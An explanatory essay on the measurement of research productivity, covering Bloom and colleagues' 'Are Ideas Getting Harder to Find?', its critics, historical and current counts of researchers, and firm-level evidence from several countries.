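# Declining research productivity per scientist, and what the number of researchers implies for forecasts of progress

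## What research productivity measures

Research productivity is the output of research divided by the effort that produced it. Economists took up the subject because the number of researchers has grown quickly while economic growth has stayed steady. Research employment in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, grew by about 4% a year between 1981 and 2003 and by nearly 3% a year from then to 2018, according to *How I Work and Other Random Points*, lecture slides by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023). Income per person in the United States has meanwhile kept growing at roughly 2% a year, as it had for a century before. If researchers produce the technology that makes economies grow, having several times as many of them should have made growth faster.

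### The ratio and its parts

The usual way of putting the two series together comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. Its four authors, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, start from an accounting identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is calculated by dividing growth by a measure of research effort based on spending. Nobody observes it directly, so an error in either the growth or the spending statistics causes an error in the productivity estimate.

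Suppose an economy grows at 2% a year with 1,000 researchers, and decades later it still grows at 2% but with 4,000. Annual growth per thousand researchers has fallen from two percentage points to half a point, so research productivity is a quarter of what it was. People outside research might not have noticed, because the economy still doubles every 35 years. Research productivity would also have fallen to a quarter if the number of researchers had stayed at 1,000 and growth had dropped to 0.5%, but then the economy would take about 140 years to double and people would notice the slowdown.

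For a whole economy, the growth rate in the equation is usually that of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Statisticians calculate it as a remainder. If output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%, then with weights of 0.3 on capital and 0.7 on labour, inputs have grown by 1.6%, and the other 1.4% is counted as TFP growth. That remainder includes the effect of better production processes, but also of anything else that changes output without changing the measured inputs. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the evidence for the OECD, Clancy gives examples from the economist Vollrath: since 2000, Americans have spent a larger share of their money on services and moved around the country less, and both changes have slowed TFP growth without having much to do with technology.

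*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, a 2021 critical essay by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, argues for dropping TFP as a measure of innovation. It notes that American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although real income per person had doubled. These are good reasons not to infer the rate of invention from TFP in one decade or one country. Bloom and colleagues use TFP only for the economy as a whole, and they average it over ten years at a time, which smooths out recessions but not the slower changes that Vollrath describes. Their case studies use transistor counts, crop yields and years of life instead.

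The denominator of the ratio, the effective number of researchers, is research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker. This is the number of researchers the money could hire if all of it went to wages. The earlier working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), uses the average income of American men with at least four years of college as the wage.

The effective number of researchers is calculated by dividing research spending by a scientist's wage, rather than by a price index. In Clancy's worked example, a scientist's salary rises from $20,000 in 1950 to $80,000 in 2000, and an industry's research spending rises from $20 million to $80 million, all in inflation-adjusted dollars. The effective number of researchers is 1,000 in both years. If half the money goes on salaries, the industry employs 500 scientists in both years, but its spending on equipment and materials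 rises from $10 million to $40 million, so each scientist has four times as much to work with.

An analyst who corrected the spending only for inflation would conclude that research effort had quadrupled. With steady growth, research productivity would then seem to have fallen to a quarter of its earlier level, even though the same number of researchers had sustained growth with the better tools that a richer economy can afford. Wages rise as technology advances, so dividing the spending by the wage removes this effect and measures research effort in people.

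Dividing research spending by the wage also roughly adjusts for talent. If the ablest people enter research first, later recruits should earn less and so add less to the effective number of researchers. Guzey and colleagues doubt that this adjustment works, because researchers' pay varies less than their ability. If so, the measure overstates both the growth in the effective number of researchers and the decline in research productivity.

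Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object to dividing this year's growth by this year's researchers, because research builds up a stock of knowledge that contributes to growth over many years. This lag matters a good deal for the ratio in any single year, but less for its long-term trend. If research effort grows by a steady 4% a year and takes twenty years to affect growth, the right denominator is always a bit less than half of this year's research effort, and the ratio falls at the same rate with either. A lag changes the trend only when the growth rate of research effort has changed.

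### The hypothesis behind the ratio

The ratio is odd because it divides a percentage by a number of people. The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology, objects that this compares a rate of growth with an absolute level of investment. The ratio takes this form because of the theory that Bloom and colleagues set out to test.

In a 1990 model by Paul Romer, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on ideas and growth, and in many models since, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers:

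ΔA/A = α × S

In the equation ΔA/A = αS, A is the level of technology, ΔA is the yearly addition to it, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. Dividing both sides by S shows that α is research productivity, the growth rate of technology per researcher. If α really is constant, a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing by a fixed percentage forever. A subsidy that permanently doubled the number of researchers would also permanently double the growth rate, for example from 3% to 6%.

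Jones pointed out in 1995 that American data contradict models in which more researchers produce faster growth, because research had expanded enormously and growth had not risen. Other economists then revised these models to fit the data. In their account, an economy might have 100 products, each with ten researchers who improve it by 2% a year. If it expands to 400 products, with the same team size and rate of improvement, the number of researchers quadruples and growth stays at 2%. Growth per researcher across the economy falls to a quarter of its earlier level, though each product is as easy to improve as before. National statistics cannot rule this out. Jones gives this as the reason for writing "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", which measures research productivity within single products and finds it falling there too.

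The ratio makes sense as a test of Romer's equation. In a 2018 interview that Guzey and colleagues quote, Romer said that Jones was right and that the theory needs some kind of diminishing returns. The word "ideas" is a problem, however, because ideas have no natural unit. In their working paper, Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant exponential growth, which means that each idea raises productivity by a fixed percentage. They call this a convenient definition and add that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Jones's 2023 slides still contain both "Exponential growth is getting harder to achieve" and, four slides later, the looser "New ideas are getting harder to find!"

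### Percentages or absolute gains

Measured research productivity depends on whether progress is counted in absolute or percentage terms, as corn yields illustrate. Clancy reports that between 1980 and 2008 American agricultural research as a whole stayed roughly constant, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. (Bloom and colleagues count only research on corn yields, which grew.) That yearly gain was 1.5% at the start, when yields were near 100 bushels, and 1.0% by the end, when they were near 150. Research productivity was therefore steady if progress is measured in bushels, but fell by a third if it is measured as percentage growth.

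Research productivity can fall when measured as percentage growth per researcher but rise when measured as absolute gain per researcher. Guzey and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a wheat field that yields 100 bushels an acre in 1970 and has a constant number of researchers. Yield growth declines gradually from 3% a year to 2% by 2010, so growth per researcher drops by a third. But the yearly gain rises from 3 bushels to 5.4, so bushels gained per researcher rise by 80%. For computer chips, research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea increases the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of them.

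Economists could measure progress in percentages where a series has grown by a steady percentage, and in absolute amounts where it has grown by a steady amount. Bloom and colleagues do this in medicine, where they count years of life saved rather than percentages because life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady number of years per decade. Guzey and colleagues object that this method makes yearly output flat in every case, so measured research productivity falls whenever the number of researchers rises, whatever happened to the technology. They add that Bloom and colleagues apply the method inconsistently, since crop yields and American TFP also grew in a straight line but were measured in percentages. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but the exception for medicine does not create the decline. A steady gain in years is a shrinking percentage of a lengthening life, so using percentages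 would have shown a steeper decline in medical research productivity.

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, turns the corn argument into a claim about whole economies. Growth theory takes it for granted that TFP rises by a constant percentage. Philippon finds that it rises by a constant amount. Set American TFP at 1 in 1947, and it has gained about 0.0245 every year since. That was growth of 2.45% at the beginning. After forty years TFP had doubled and the same step was worth about 1.2%, and after sixty years about 1%. On this view the American productivity slowdown is an illusion that comes from expecting an exponential curve. (The euro area and Japan did slow down, even by the additive standard.)

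Philippon's main evidence is that an additive model, in which TFP grows along a straight line, forecasts better than an exponential one. When both models are fitted to American TFP from 1947 to 1983 and extended to 2019, the additive model lands much closer to the actual figures. In data for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, the additive model gave better ten-year forecasts for every country, and the exponential model's errors were 30% to 60% larger. The theoretical difference is that in the exponential model, every advance enlarges all later advances without limit. Philippon illustrates this by supposing that the American productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier. Today's TFP would then be 58% higher under the exponential model and about 10% higher under the additive model, and Philippon finds the smaller figure far easier to believe.

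Philippon estimates that the yearly increase in TFP jumped around 1930 in the United States, and in Britain around 1830 and at some point between 1650 and 1700. Because the increase itself has grown, growth looks much less additive over centuries. A comment in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a critique which finds that exponential curves do better over long periods when the two models are compared fairly. Philippon (2023), a revised version of the paper, reports a statistical test that still favours the additive model even when the test starts from a strong presumption against it. The additive model describes American TFP well at least for the decades since the Second World War.

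Clancy answers the general objection in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an article in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun. The article presents the objection in its most persuasive form. A cook who invents one recipe a year adds 10% to a book of ten recipes but only 1% to a book of a hundred, even though inventing a recipe has become no harder.

Clancy answers that growth models already allow for this. In the version that Bloom and colleagues use to justify dividing research spending by a wage, a given amount of real resources (people, equipment, materials) always yields the same absolute gain. Say technology stands at 100 and the economy puts 10 units of resources into research, which add 2. When technology reaches 200, the economy is twice as rich, so the same share of its income pays for 20 units, which add 4. Growth is 2% both times. Wages have doubled too, so the effective number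 of researchers has not changed. If each unit of resources delivers a constant absolute gain, then, a constant effective number of researchers should deliver constant percentage growth. The case studies show that it doesn't, which means the absolute gain per unit of resources has fallen.

This reply is strong, and many critics of the paper miss it, though it assumes that research tools improve in step with the economy. Clancy's other argument, that people care about percentages because they are used to steady percentage progress, is weaker. The article's own examples of what people are used to include computers that double in speed, but also crops that yield "a couple more bushels per year", which is an absolute gain.

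In Philippon's theory, the yearly addition to TFP depends on how many people do research, and a constant number of researchers gives a constant addition. But the number of researchers has grown, which makes constant additions hard to explain. Philippon acknowledges the problem and mentions two possible explanations. Researchers may be spread over ever more products, which Bloom and colleagues tested by studying single products. Or research may have strongly diminishing returns, which amounts to declining research productivity. In their 2021 reply to Guzey and colleagues, Bloom and colleagues said that linear growth strengthens their case, because if exponentially growing research produces only linear progress, exponential progress must be harder still.

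So for chips, and for corn as Clancy presents it, whether research productivity has fallen depends on the choice of unit. For the American economy, it has fallen in both absolute and percentage terms, because the yearly addition to TFP has stayed roughly constant while the number of researchers has grown many times over.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Writers on this subject move quickly between three claims, each of which can be true without the others: progress is slowing, progress per researcher is falling, and ideas are getting harder to find.

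Whether progress is slowing depends on growth alone. In the example with 4,000 researchers, research productivity fell by three-quarters, but progress did not slow. Clancy makes the same point about the real economy, where ideas may have become harder to find but society has also been trying harder to find them. Progress slows only when research effort stops rising fast enough to offset the fall in research productivity. Someone who uses Philippon's measure of progress can accept every figure for the number of researchers and still deny that American progress has slowed.

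One possible cause of falling progress per researcher is that ideas are getting harder to find, meaning that the problems left to solve yield less to the same effort than they used to. Clancy lists some other possible causes: companies have withdrawn from basic science, the scientific workforce has aged, and competition for citations may steer scientists away from riskier work. Any of these would lower output per researcher, and reform could in principle reverse them.

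Measured research productivity may also fall because of what happens after the research is done. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the hypothetical example of plant breeders who keep producing better seeds that farmers, out of caution or ignorance, do not buy. Yields stagnate, and research productivity as Bloom and colleagues measure it falls, even though the breeders are as inventive as ever. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, find a similar pattern in 45 years of data on American firms. Patents per unit of research input have risen, while the growth that remains after accounting for firms' patenting has fallen. Patents, like crop yields, are only a rough proxy for ideas.

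A Progress Forum post, *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, argues that ideas do get harder to find, but that people also get better at finding them as the number of researchers grows and their methods become more efficient. If methods improved fast enough, output per researcher could hold steady or rise even while the problems grew harder.

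## How many researchers there are and have been

The number of scientists has grown faster than the population for as long as anyone can trace. The best-known estimates come from Derek de Solla Price, a historian who founded the statistical study of science. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965), he reported that scientific manpower and literature had doubled every 10 to 15 years since Newton's time, growing nearly a millionfold in almost 300 years. A millionfold increase is twenty doublings, so the average doubling time must have been close to 15 years. His estimate in *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, an enlarged edition of a 1963 book, is only 100,000-fold over three centuries, or a doubling about every 18 years.

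Nobody took a census of scientists in 1700, so the evidence for the early centuries is about publications. Price's most famous graph shows the number of journals ever founded, which rose tenfold every 50 years. Price treated that number as a stand-in for any measure of the size of science, as the physicist Goodstein explains in *The Big Crunch* (1994).

Price did not expect this growth to last. He thought the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling behind the old trend since about 1950, and that their free growth would end within 30 to 45 years. Science worldwide might still grow at its usual pace as developing countries built up their own research. Goodstein's figures for American physics fit Price's prediction for the United States well. Universities there awarded about 10 physics doctorates a year in 1900, 100 in 1930 and 1,000 in 1970. The number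 then stayed near 1,000, whereas the old trend would have taken it to 10,000 by 1994.

### Current counts

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, publishes the standard world totals. It counted 7.8 million researchers in 2013, 21% more than in 2007, according to CONAHEC's *Report Shows Global Disparities in Where Researchers Work*. By 2018 there were 8.8 million, 13.7% more than in 2014, as the news service Science|Business reported in *Number of scientists worldwide reaches 8.8M* (2021). In both periods the number grew a little over 3% a year, a rate that doubles it about every 22 years. At that pace the world would have roughly 11 million researchers in 2026.

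These counts are full-time equivalents, which Our World in Data's *Researchers in R&D per million people* defines as hours spent on research and development (R&D) divided by the hours in a normal working year. Two lecturers who each spend half their time on research count as one researcher.

China has supplied much of the growth, as Price's second prediction would suggest. In 2013 it had 19.1% of the world's researchers, compared with 22.2% for the European Union and 16.7% for the United States. By 2018 it had 1.87 million, after growing 7.2% in a year, according to CSET's *Analysis of the State of Chinese R&D Personnel Development in 2018*. That was about 21% of UNESCO's world total. Chinese companies employed 126,000 researchers in 1991 and 1.54 million in 2022, according to OECD data in CEIC's *China Number of Researchers and Personnel on Research and Development*. China also overtook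 the United States in research spending in 2024, with $1.03 trillion to $1.01 trillion, according to OECD figures in Hourihan's *It's Official*.

Rich countries have also kept adding researchers. In the average OECD member country, researchers rose from 0.8% of employment in 2015 to 1.1% in 2024 (OECD, 2026). Because both figures are rounded, the share could have grown by anywhere from about a quarter to a half.

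R&D spending has grown faster than the number of researchers. World spending grew 4.9% a year after inflation between 2015 and 2023, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). Some of the extra spending presumably went on higher pay and better equipment, which is why Bloom and colleagues divide spending by a wage.

### What the counts leave out

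The OECD defines researchers as people who design or oversee R&D, including many engineers and managers. Its wider category, R&D personnel, also includes technicians and support staff. Researchers make up 68% of R&D personnel on average in the OECD and the EU, but only 42% in China, so the choice of category changes the comparison between countries. Xinhua's *China leads world in full-time equivalent of R&D personnel* (2023) reports that China's R&D personnel grew from 3.2 million in 2012 to 6.4 million in 2022. If 42% of them were researchers, China had about 2.7 million researchers in 2022.

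The official figures come mainly from surveys of employers. An amateur astronomer has no employer to report the work, and a firm that improves its products without calling this research may report no research. An engineer who fixes problems on a production line may add to technology without working on an R&D project.

Ayan, Haak and Ginther (2021), in *How many researchers are there in the world?*, tried to find out how much R&D work employers' reports miss. UNESCO had estimated that the United States had 2.2 million full-time-equivalent R&D personnel by extrapolating from a baseline about twenty years old. Ayan and colleagues used a survey that asks American college graduates what they do at work. About 3.4 million said R&D was their primary activity, 6.1 million said it was their secondary activity, and another 11.3 million said it took up at least a tenth of their time. The paper converts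 these numbers into full-time equivalents, for example by counting a full-time worker whose secondary activity is R&D as a quarter of a person. The total is 5.7 million, 2.6 times UNESCO's figure.

Extrapolating the American pattern to other countries also gives much larger world totals. Employer surveys find 14 million full-time-equivalent R&D personnel, while the extrapolation gives 23 million. In headcount, it gives 35 million people whose main activity is R&D, or 97 million including those for whom R&D is secondary. The authors call this a thought experiment, and it depends heavily on the assumption that graduates elsewhere divide their time as Americans do. It also leaves out anyone without a degree.

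Undercounting researchers by the same proportion every year does not bias estimates of trends. If official statistics had always missed half of all researchers, true research productivity would be half the measured level in every year, but it would decline at the same rate. If coverage improves over time, however, part of the measured growth in research effort comes from counting a larger share of researchers, and measured productivity falls faster than true productivity. For example, an employer survey would have missed many Victorian inventors but would count more of their modern successors, who work in corporate laboratories that report their staff every year.

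A head count also gives every researcher the same weight. Price estimated that about half of all papers come from a small group of authors, equal in number to the square root of the total. In a country with a million publishing scientists, 1,000 would write half the papers and probably 70% to 80% of the important ones. By this rule, the profession must quadruple for its productive core to double. A review of Price's book in The New York Review of Books gives a doubling time of 20 years for very good science, compared with 10 to 15 years for science as a whole.

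### Why most scientists who ever lived are alive

Price is also the source of the often-repeated claim that 80% to 90% of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive now. This follows from steady exponential growth in the number of scientists, so it would hold in any century with such growth.

Suppose the number of people who enter science each year doubles every T years, and each of them lives for L years after entering. When entrants double every T years, so does the total number of people who have ever entered. L years ago, that total was smaller than today's by a factor of 2^(L/T). Everyone in it has since died, and everyone who entered later is still alive. So

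share alive = 1 − 2^(−L/T)

If the number of new scientists doubles every 15 years (T = 15) and each lives 45 years after entering the field (L = 45), the total number of people who have ever become scientists doubles three times in 45 years. One-eighth of today's total had therefore entered by 45 years ago, and the other 87.5% are still alive. If the number of new scientists doubles only every 30 years, the share still alive drops to about 65%.

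| Entrants double every | Growth per year | Share alive (L = 45) | Scientists now, compared with a century ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7.2% | 96% | 1,000 times as many |
| 15 years | 4.7% | 87.5% | 100 times as many |
| 22 years | 3.2% | 76% | 23 times as many |
| 30 years | 2.3% | 65% | 10 times as many |

Goodstein points out that the claim has been true for nearly 300 years but cannot stay true for much longer, because if the number of scientists kept growing faster than the population, there would eventually be more scientists than people. Only about 5% of all the people who have ever lived are alive today. If a profession admitted the same number of people every year for 300 years, 15% of everyone who had ever belonged to it would be alive.

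Gastfriend checked the claim in the title of *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today* against the number of doctorates awarded in the United States, Britain, Australia, India and China. American numbers levelled off after 1971, but China's growth made up for it, and the combined total has doubled about every 18 years since 1961. Assuming that scientists graduate at 27 and die at 80, Gastfriend found that 90% were still alive. The data are weak for the early decades because most of the series began in 1999, and Gastfriend extended them back in a straight line to each country's first doctorate. The count also leaves out everyone before 1900.

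Wang and Barabási (2021), in *Big Science*, still put the share of all scientists in history who are alive today at 80% to 90%, and mention that the scientific literature doubles every 12 years. But UNESCO's count of researchers doubles only about every 22 years. If that rate continued, the share alive would settle near 76%, though this would take decades because many of today's scientists entered when the profession was growing faster. If the number of entrants doubled every 15 years until 45 years ago and every 22 years since, the share would now be about 82%.

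### From head counts to forecasts

Forecasting progress from the number of scientists starts with the assumption that the average scientist discovers as much as ever. If so, total discoveries grow in proportion to the number of scientists who have worked, and most discoveries should date from living memory. Price drew this conclusion in a passage that Today in Science History reprints, writing that a young scientist starting out could expect 80% to 90% of all scientific work to take place within his own career.

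The yearly rate of discovery should also have risen with the number of scientists. If that number doubled every 22 years, the rate would now be 23 times as high as a century ago, or 100 times as high with Price's doubling time of 15 years. A forecaster who believed this would expect the next few decades to produce more discoveries than all of earlier history.

Economic growth in the United States does not fit the assumption of constant output per scientist, whether measured in absolute or percentage terms. *Scientific stagnation*, a collection of notes, quotes a calculation by the economist Benjamin Jones for 1900 to 2000. The number of knowledge-producing workers rose about 19-fold, while income per person, used as a proxy for productivity, rose about sixfold at a steady 1.8% a year. The absolute yearly gain was therefore six times as large at the end of the century, but 19 times as many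 people produced it, so each contributed about 32% as much as in 1900. Measured as percentage growth, each contributed only about 5% as much.

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Is Science Slowing Down?* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) that constant progress from exponentially growing inputs should be the null hypothesis, though most commentators treat it as a puzzle. He had been to a conference about the findings of Bloom and colleagues, and argued in response that it would be absurd to expect progress to grow in proportion to the number of researchers. American growth was about 2% in 1930. If it had risen in line with a 25-fold increase in researchers, it would now be 50% a year, and someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned $50 million in 2018. If ten founders of psychology made ten great discoveries in a generation, today's hundred thousand experimental psychologists should be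 making a hundred thousand. Ancient Greece had perhaps a thousandth as many scientists as the modern West, yet it is hard to believe that the West makes a thousand times as many great discoveries.

Alexander concludes that the easy discoveries were made first. One chemist found phosphorus in urine in the seventeenth century, whereas element 117 required a rare isotope made in Tennessee, an accelerator in Russia, and theorists around the world. Alexander rejects two other explanations, that only a few geniuses matter and that universities have got worse. A larger population should have produced more geniuses, and a decline in universities could not explain a pattern that runs from Athens to the present and also appears in art and sport. These arguments show that neither explanation is enough by itself, but either could still account for part of the fall since 1930.

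Some of these examples are better than others. An introductory psychology textbook has room for only so many great discoveries, however many psychologists there are, so counting the discoveries in it tells us little about the field's total output. Alexander also cites marathon records, which have not improved faster even though far more people now run. But runners do not build on earlier records as scientists build on earlier results, and the human body limits how fast they can run. The growth example is the best. It shows that growth is not proportional to the number of researchers, the objection Charles Jones raised against Romer's model in 1995.

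But rejecting proportional growth does not make constant growth the default. Exponentially growing inputs could also produce accelerating or slowing progress, depending on how quickly the problems get harder. Alexander acknowledges that the Industrial Revolution bent every long-run trend upwards. Although constant growth describes the American economy well over the past century, it is a poor description of the past thousand years.

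Price had made a similar suggestion in 1965. Going from one paper to two seemed about as hard for an author as going from 100 to 200, and Price conjectured that a field's real stature might likewise follow the logarithm of the number of people in it. A field that doubles in size every 15 years would then gain the same amount of stature in each 15-year period.

If steady progress has required ever more researchers, then progress should slow when their number stops growing. Someone made this argument to Alexander at the conference, and Price had foreseen the limit in 1963. He noted that science had grown by five orders of magnitude, and that two more would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog". The limit is not yet close. Researchers are 1.1% of workers in the average OECD country, and five more doublings would bring their share to about 35%. But countries may run short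 of people able and willing to do research long before then, and a shrinking population would bring the limit closer. Once the number of researchers stopped growing, they would still make discoveries, but each further advance would take them longer.

Alexander's first reply was that people who say straight trend lines can't continue have often been wrong. He noted that a million transistors on a chip would have sounded ridiculous in 1970. This doesn't answer the objection, because the number of researchers behind the transistor trend grew 18-fold while the trend stayed straight, so the trend can't show what would have happened without that growth.

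The second reply was that AI systems could also do research. Alexander cited a survey in which people working on AI expected such systems to begin doing science about thirty years later. Their supply depends on computing power rather than on births and decades of schooling. If they can do the work of human scientists, total research effort could grow far faster than it ever has, which would speed up progress.

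The same history supports two opposite forecasts: progress slows if research continues to depend on people and their number levels off, or accelerates if AI adds researchers in bulk. Falling research productivity would limit the acceleration, because AI researchers would face the same harder problems. A single large increase in their number would speed up progress for a while, but the effect would fade as technology advanced unless the number kept growing. *Scientific stagnation* describes a possible outcome in which computing power grows exponentially but the remaining problems get harder at the same rate, so progress continues much as before.

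## Growth per researcher in whole economies and in firms

The longest record of research productivity covers the whole American economy. Bloom and colleagues estimate that between the 1930s and the 2000s, American research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. At that rate of decline, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

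Bloom and colleagues describe the series as another way of making Charles Jones's 1995 point that growth had not risen with research. The series also quantifies the decline, and forecasters can extrapolate that figure, so the details of the calculation matter.

### The American series

Bloom and colleagues compare TFP growth with investment in "intellectual property products" from the national accounts, divided by the wage of college graduates. That investment is mostly R&D, but it also includes software, music, books and films, and few people would call making a film research. However, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) report in *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* that a simple count of American researchers follows nearly the same path as this measure.

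Most of the 41-fold fall comes from growth in research effort. If TFP had grown as fast in the 2000s as in the 1930s, research productivity would still have fallen 23-fold. Slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. The finding that research productivity fell steeply therefore doesn't depend on the disputed claim that American growth has slowed.

Research productivity also fell unevenly. In their earlier working paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated that it fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, but only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s. This implies a nearly fivefold fall between the 1960s and the 1980s, when TFP growth slumped. Since then the decline has averaged roughly 2.5% a year, half the long-run rate of 5.1%. Forecasters who extrapolate the long-run rate are implicitly assuming that slumps like that of the 1970s will recur.

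The choice of wage also makes some difference. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able. If so, the wage for a given level of ability has risen faster than the statistics show. When Bloom and colleagues add one percentage point a year to wage growth, the decline in research productivity slows from 5.1% to 4.1% a year, which amounts to about a 20-fold fall over the whole period.

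### Mismeasured growth, foreign research and new products

TFP misses some innovation altogether. Guzey and colleagues give the example of Wikipedia, which has over 60 times as many articles as Encyclopaedia Britannica but is free and so adds almost nothing to GDP. Britannica's sales had counted towards GDP, but it stopped printing in 2012 after 244 years, so the switch to a better product lowered measured output.

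Omissions like this exaggerate the fall in research productivity, but the missing growth would have to be implausibly large to account for all of it. If true TFP growth in the 2000s was twice the official figure, research productivity fell about 20-fold instead of 41-fold. For research productivity to have stayed constant, true growth would have to have been 41 times the official figure.

American companies also use ideas from abroad, so the denominator should perhaps include foreign researchers. Research productivity still falls when they are included, because research has grown abroad as well. The number of researchers in OECD countries rose 3.4-fold from 1981 to 2015. With China and Russia included, it rose 1.9-fold from 1994 to 2015. When Bloom and colleagues use these broader counts, the decline is about as large or larger. Foreign research could explain the American decline only if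 the United States had been getting fewer ideas from abroad over time.

In the national series, research productivity fell even though TFP growth includes the contribution of new technologies. This is good evidence against the idea that research productivity falls within each technology but holds steady for the economy because new technologies replace those that run out of improvements, as electric power followed steam.

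The other possibility is that the number of products has grown as fast as the number of researchers. Miyagawa and Ishikawa (2019), in *On the Decline of R&D Efficiency*, note that when the economists Ha and Howitt tested rival growth models on long-run American data in 2007, the model with a growing number of products fitted. National statistics cannot rule this possibility out, so settling the matter requires data on firms or single products.

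### American listed firms

Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation for companies on the American stock market that report R&D spending. They treated a firm's sales growth as its research output and compared one decade's average with the next. Among the 1,712 firms they could follow over two decades, research productivity fell 3.9-fold on average, though it rose in about 22% of firms. Among the 469 firms with three decades of data, it rose in only 12%.

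Sales are a crude measure of innovation. In What's New Under the Sun, Clancy points out that a firm can increase its sales by entering a new market without inventing anything, and finds the firm-level results convincing only alongside the other evidence. The estimated decline also depends heavily on the measure used. Over three decades, with the faster wage growth described above, research productivity fell by 10.1% a year using sales, 13.5% using employment, and only 3.4% using sales per worker, the closest of the three to what economists mean by productivity.

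Bloom and colleagues used a narrow sample, keeping about one in nine of the 15,128 firms they began with. To be included, a firm needed at least three years of growth data in each of two consecutive decades, and its average growth had to be positive in both. They excluded decades of negative growth because, in their view, innovation does not make a firm shrink and negative research productivity would make no sense.

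But research often fails, and a firm whose new products don't sell may well shrink. Excluding shrinking firms leaves a sample of firms whose research more or less worked. The estimate therefore understates the decline if failures have become more common over time, and overstates it if they have become rarer.

Firms also have a life cycle. Suppose every firm grows by 20% a year with ten researchers in its first decade on the stock market, and by 10% a year with twenty researchers in its second. Its growth per researcher falls fourfold, from two percentage points to half a point, which is about the fall Bloom and colleagues found. Yet if new firms keep arriving and follow the same path, research productivity in the whole economy stays the same. Comparing the same firms over time cannot distinguish this life cycle from a real decline in research productivity.

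The test doesn't rule out a growing number of products as the explanation for the decline either, because a growing firm can add products just as a growing economy can. Bloom and colleagues also found a decline among about 1,300 manufacturers in census data, which include private companies and the subsidiaries of foreign ones, but those firms age and add products too.

### Germany, China and Japan

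*A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) applies the same method to German firms from 1992 to 2017 and Chinese listed firms from 2001 to 2019. The German survey includes many small firms, with a median of 31 employees. The table gives average changes per year.

| Measure of growth | Germany: research effort | Germany: research productivity | China: research effort | China: research productivity |
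|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +3.8% | −7.8% | +21.4% | −27.3% |
| Employment | +2.8% | −7.0% | +24.0% | −15.4% |
| Sales per worker | +1.5% | −2.4% | +21.0% | −23.1% |
| Sales of new products | +4.9% | −3.7% | n/a | n/a |
| Stock-market value | n/a | n/a | +21.2% | −29.3% |

Research productivity in German firms fell by an average of 5.2% a year. Boeing and Hünermund compare this with the figure for the whole American economy and call the two remarkably similar. In American listed firms, however, research productivity fell by around 10% a year, about twice as fast as in German firms. The replication also keeps the rule that excludes decades of negative growth, so it confirms the result without testing that rule.

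In China, research productivity fell by an average of 23.8% a year, a rate that would halve it every three years. Ideas are very unlikely to be running out that fast. Research effort that grows by 21% a year increases nearly sevenfold in a decade, and few firms could raise their growth rate sevenfold to match, however plentiful ideas were. Many Chinese firms were also just starting to do research. The share of listed firms with R&D rose from 40% in the first decade to 91% in the second. Within the 2010s, the decline slowed to 7.3% a year.

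Whether research productivity rose or fell in Japanese manufacturing depends on whether 2009, the worst year of the financial crisis, is included. Miyagawa and Ishikawa used industry-level data to compare TFP growth per unit of research effort in 1996–2005 and 2006–2015. Research productivity rose in nearly every branch of manufacturing when they left out 2009, but fell in manufacturing as a whole when they included it. With 2009 included, manufacturing research productivity also fell in the United States, Germany, France and Britain. Of the five countries, the United States had the steepest decline and Japan the smallest.

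Miyagawa and Ishikawa also describe earlier Japanese work that found the return on research had fallen nationally but stayed constant within firms. Another study attributed the national decline to companies moving their research facilities abroad. In both cases, the national trend came from changes in which firms and laboratories the statistics covered.

Newer data, up to 2018, show a clearer fall. Miyagawa's *Declining R&D efficiency* reports that TFP growth in Japanese manufacturing dropped from 1.96% a year in the late 1990s to 0.85% in the 2010s, while research effort rose by about 15%. Growth per unit of research therefore fell by more than 60%, almost entirely because growth slowed. In the United States, most of the decline comes from rising research effort. The objection that TFP changes for reasons unrelated to research therefore applies much more strongly to the Japanese result.

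### From research to patents, and from patents to growth

All these studies infer the number of ideas from growth, so they cannot show whether researchers are finding fewer ideas or each idea is adding less to growth. Fort and colleagues separate these possibilities by using patent counts to measure ideas. They linked American patents to census records of private employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021. Their data also show the usual puzzle, with R&D spending roughly tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed about flat.

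Patents per dollar of R&D, after inflation, rose about 1.5-fold between the late 1970s and the 2010s. This ratio covers only firms in the government's R&D surveys, and those firms hold around 60% of patents. Among listed companies, the ratio ended the period lower than it began. But listed companies' share of American patents shrank from 63% to 55%. Manufacturers' share fell from over 70% to 30%, while software, wholesale and professional-services firms gained share. A study confined to listed companies, such as the one by Bloom and colleagues, therefore misses a growing share of American patents.

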